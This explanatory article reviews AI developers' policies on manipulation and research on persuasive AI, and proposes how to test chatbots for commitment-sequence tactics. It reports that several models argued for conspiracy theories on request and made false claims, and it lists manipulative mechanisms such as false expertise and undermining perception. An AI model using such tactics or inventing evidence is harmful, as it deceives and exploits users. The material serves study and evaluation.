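Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts using facts to help people make "choices that align with their own interest" with "exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into making harmful choices". The company's safety framework now includes an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm.

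This threshold concerns what a model is capable of, so a shopping assistant that sold people unwanted subscriptions would fall far below it. Many cases also fall between the two definitions. For example, openly making a series of requests for a good charity doesn't trick anyone into a harmful choice, but it doesn't rely only on facts and evidence either.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had tracked persuasion as one of four risks since 2023, and had rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category in 2024. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. A high persuasion score therefore no longer triggers the framework's limits on releasing a model.

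In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models' behaviour, OpenAI told them never to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including "human agency" and "honesty and transparency". The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within limits that OpenAI sets. The 2025 rule doesn't fit most of the experiments with hidden aims well, because the agenda in them belonged to the operator who wrote the system prompt, not to the model. A value such as human agency can cover those cases, but it leaves more to the model's judgement.

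Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, states that Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a check, it adds that if Claude is influencing someone "in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong. Operators can restrict and adapt what Claude does, but they may not turn it against users.

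The disclosure check would catch a chatbot that asks for small agreements while hiding the large request it is leading up to, but not the charity's chatbot, which explains its plan.

### Mitigations aimed at mechanisms

Company policies usually prohibit particular results, such as encouraging self-harm. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that developers should also look at how a model influences people, because whether a result is harmful often depends on circumstances the developer can't see. Encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, but exploiting a bias to persuade them damages both users' decision-making.

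They grouped the ways a model can persuade into six mechanisms and ranked them by the risk that the process itself does harm:

| Risk | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming false expertise |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Making people doubt their own perception |
| Intermediate | Seeming human | Using a human name or simulating feelings |
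| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery |
| Intermediate | Altering the choice environment | Setting a default option |
| Lower | Personalisation | Adapting to a user's opinions |

The list, which El-Sayed and colleagues describe as a starting point, includes neither priming nor commitment. But they warn that long conversations allow persuasion in "small and sometimes unnoticeable increments", which is a fair description of commitment escalation.

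For each mechanism, a developer can first measure how often a model uses it and have testers try to provoke it. The developer can then instruct the model to avoid it. El-Sayed and colleagues caution that instructions take few resources but are fragile, because it is often unclear why a particular wording works. The developer can also build a classifier, a program that labels each reply as manipulative or not. A general language model can do this labelling from a written definition and a few examples, but a determined attacker may find ways around it. Further training on labelled examples tends to improve accuracy, and in one study 80 examples were enough for good results. Developers can also change what they reward in training, or study the model's internal workings.

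Several of the same researchers worked on Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people, which put part of this programme into practice. The team used a language model to label eight manipulative cues, most of which correspond to entries in the 2024 list. More cues did not reliably mean more influence, which is a problem for the approach. A model could also influence people through a mechanism that nobody had listed.

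### Telling a model to be accurate

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the easiest of these mitigations to apply, an instruction to the model. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

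| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

The standard safeguards made almost no difference, but the instruction to be accurate reduced the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds without significantly weakening the arguments against them. Costello and colleagues recruited the participants for each version separately, so the comparison is not randomised, but recruitment alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

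The instruction reduced the model's effect on belief in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, often because the accurate facts it presented pointed the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard version's effect. Weaker arguments account for roughly four points of the overall reduction, and the conversations that went the other way account for roughly three.

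Some of the effect remained because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out the ordinary explanation. Checking each claim separately would not reveal the omission.

The last experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points in that group. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% and raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 behaved much like Claude. Anthropic's published rules against deceiving users evidently did not prevent Claude from doing this, so outsiders have to test models as well as read their developers' promises.

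### Why accuracy does not rule out a commitment sequence

A commitment sequence can consist almost entirely of questions and requests, which are neither true nor false. In the earlier example about pigs, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the chatbot's questions or its request for a promise to sign. If the chatbot later reminds the user of that promise, the reminder is accurate.

An accuracy rule would still stop the chatbot from claiming that the user had promised something they hadn't, or that a signature created a duty to donate. A stricter rule against misleading people by omission would also stop a low-ball offer that leaves out a charge. But the foot-in-the-door technique doesn't require a false belief about the product, the cause or the price. It may work through a feeling of obligation that the chatbot never mentions.

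A rule against the commitment technique would have to govern the order of requests. A developer could require a model to state its largest request first, to tell users that an earlier answer doesn't bind them, or to avoid citing an agreement it prompted a few minutes earlier. Such rules should still allow a programme to hold a smoker to a pledge if she asks it to.

### How to test for a commitment sequence

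In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes five kinds of evaluation used at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. From simplest to most demanding, they are tests of whether a model refuses to influence people, automated conversations with simulated users, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, analysis of real chat logs, and randomised trials with people. Automated tests can show what a model does, but how much it influences someone depends on the person, the setting and the length of the conversation.

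An evaluator could start by using simulated users to test whether a model builds commitment sequences without being told to. The operator's prompt would set a goal, such as recruiting monthly donors, but would not name a strategy. A person or a second model would then look for conversations in which the chatbot gets the user to agree to something small and then uses that agreement to support a larger request. They would have to read each conversation in full, because every message might look harmless on its own.

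A randomised trial could then measure the effect on people. Suppose 6,000 adults talk to a charity's chatbot, which finally asks them to donate £8 a month. The chatbot first asks half of them, the stepwise group, for a statement of support and then a pledge to help. The other half, the direct-request group, get the same facts in a conversation of the same length, with neutral questions in place of the small agreements. Two weeks later, before any money has left the donors' accounts, the evaluator asks them all to keep or cancel the donation, with one click for either.

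The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome, out of 3,000 people per group | Direct request | Small agreements first | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to donate | 600 (20%) | 720 (24%) | 4 points (1.9 to 6.1) |
| Agreed, then cancelled | 60 (2%) | 150 (5%) | 3 points (2.1 to 3.9) |
| Agreed and kept the donation | 540 (18%) | 570 (19%) | 1 point (−1.0 to 3.0) |

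The small agreements produced 120 more donors, but 90 more people later changed their minds. Most of the gain therefore came from people who did not want to donate once they had time to think, and the lasting gain could be zero. An evaluator who stopped at the end of the conversation would have reported a clear success.

The percentages include everyone the evaluator assigned to each group, even those who closed the chat early. Leaving out people who quit before the final request could exaggerate the effect, as leaving out people who refused a badge did for the blood charity. To measure regret, the evaluator should also compare cancellations among everyone in each group, because people who agree after small steps may differ from those who agree to a direct request.

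Letting people reverse the decision would be a stronger test than asking whether they regret it, because someone who wants to seem consistent may defend a donation they would gladly cancel. Some donors will not respond, and the evaluator should report how the result changes if all of them wanted to keep the donation or all wanted to cancel.

The evaluator could also explain the chatbot's strategy to a random half of the donors in each group just before they choose. This would turn Anthropic's disclosure check into a measurement. If the donors who hear the explanation cancel much more often than the rest, the operator was relying on donors not knowing the strategy.
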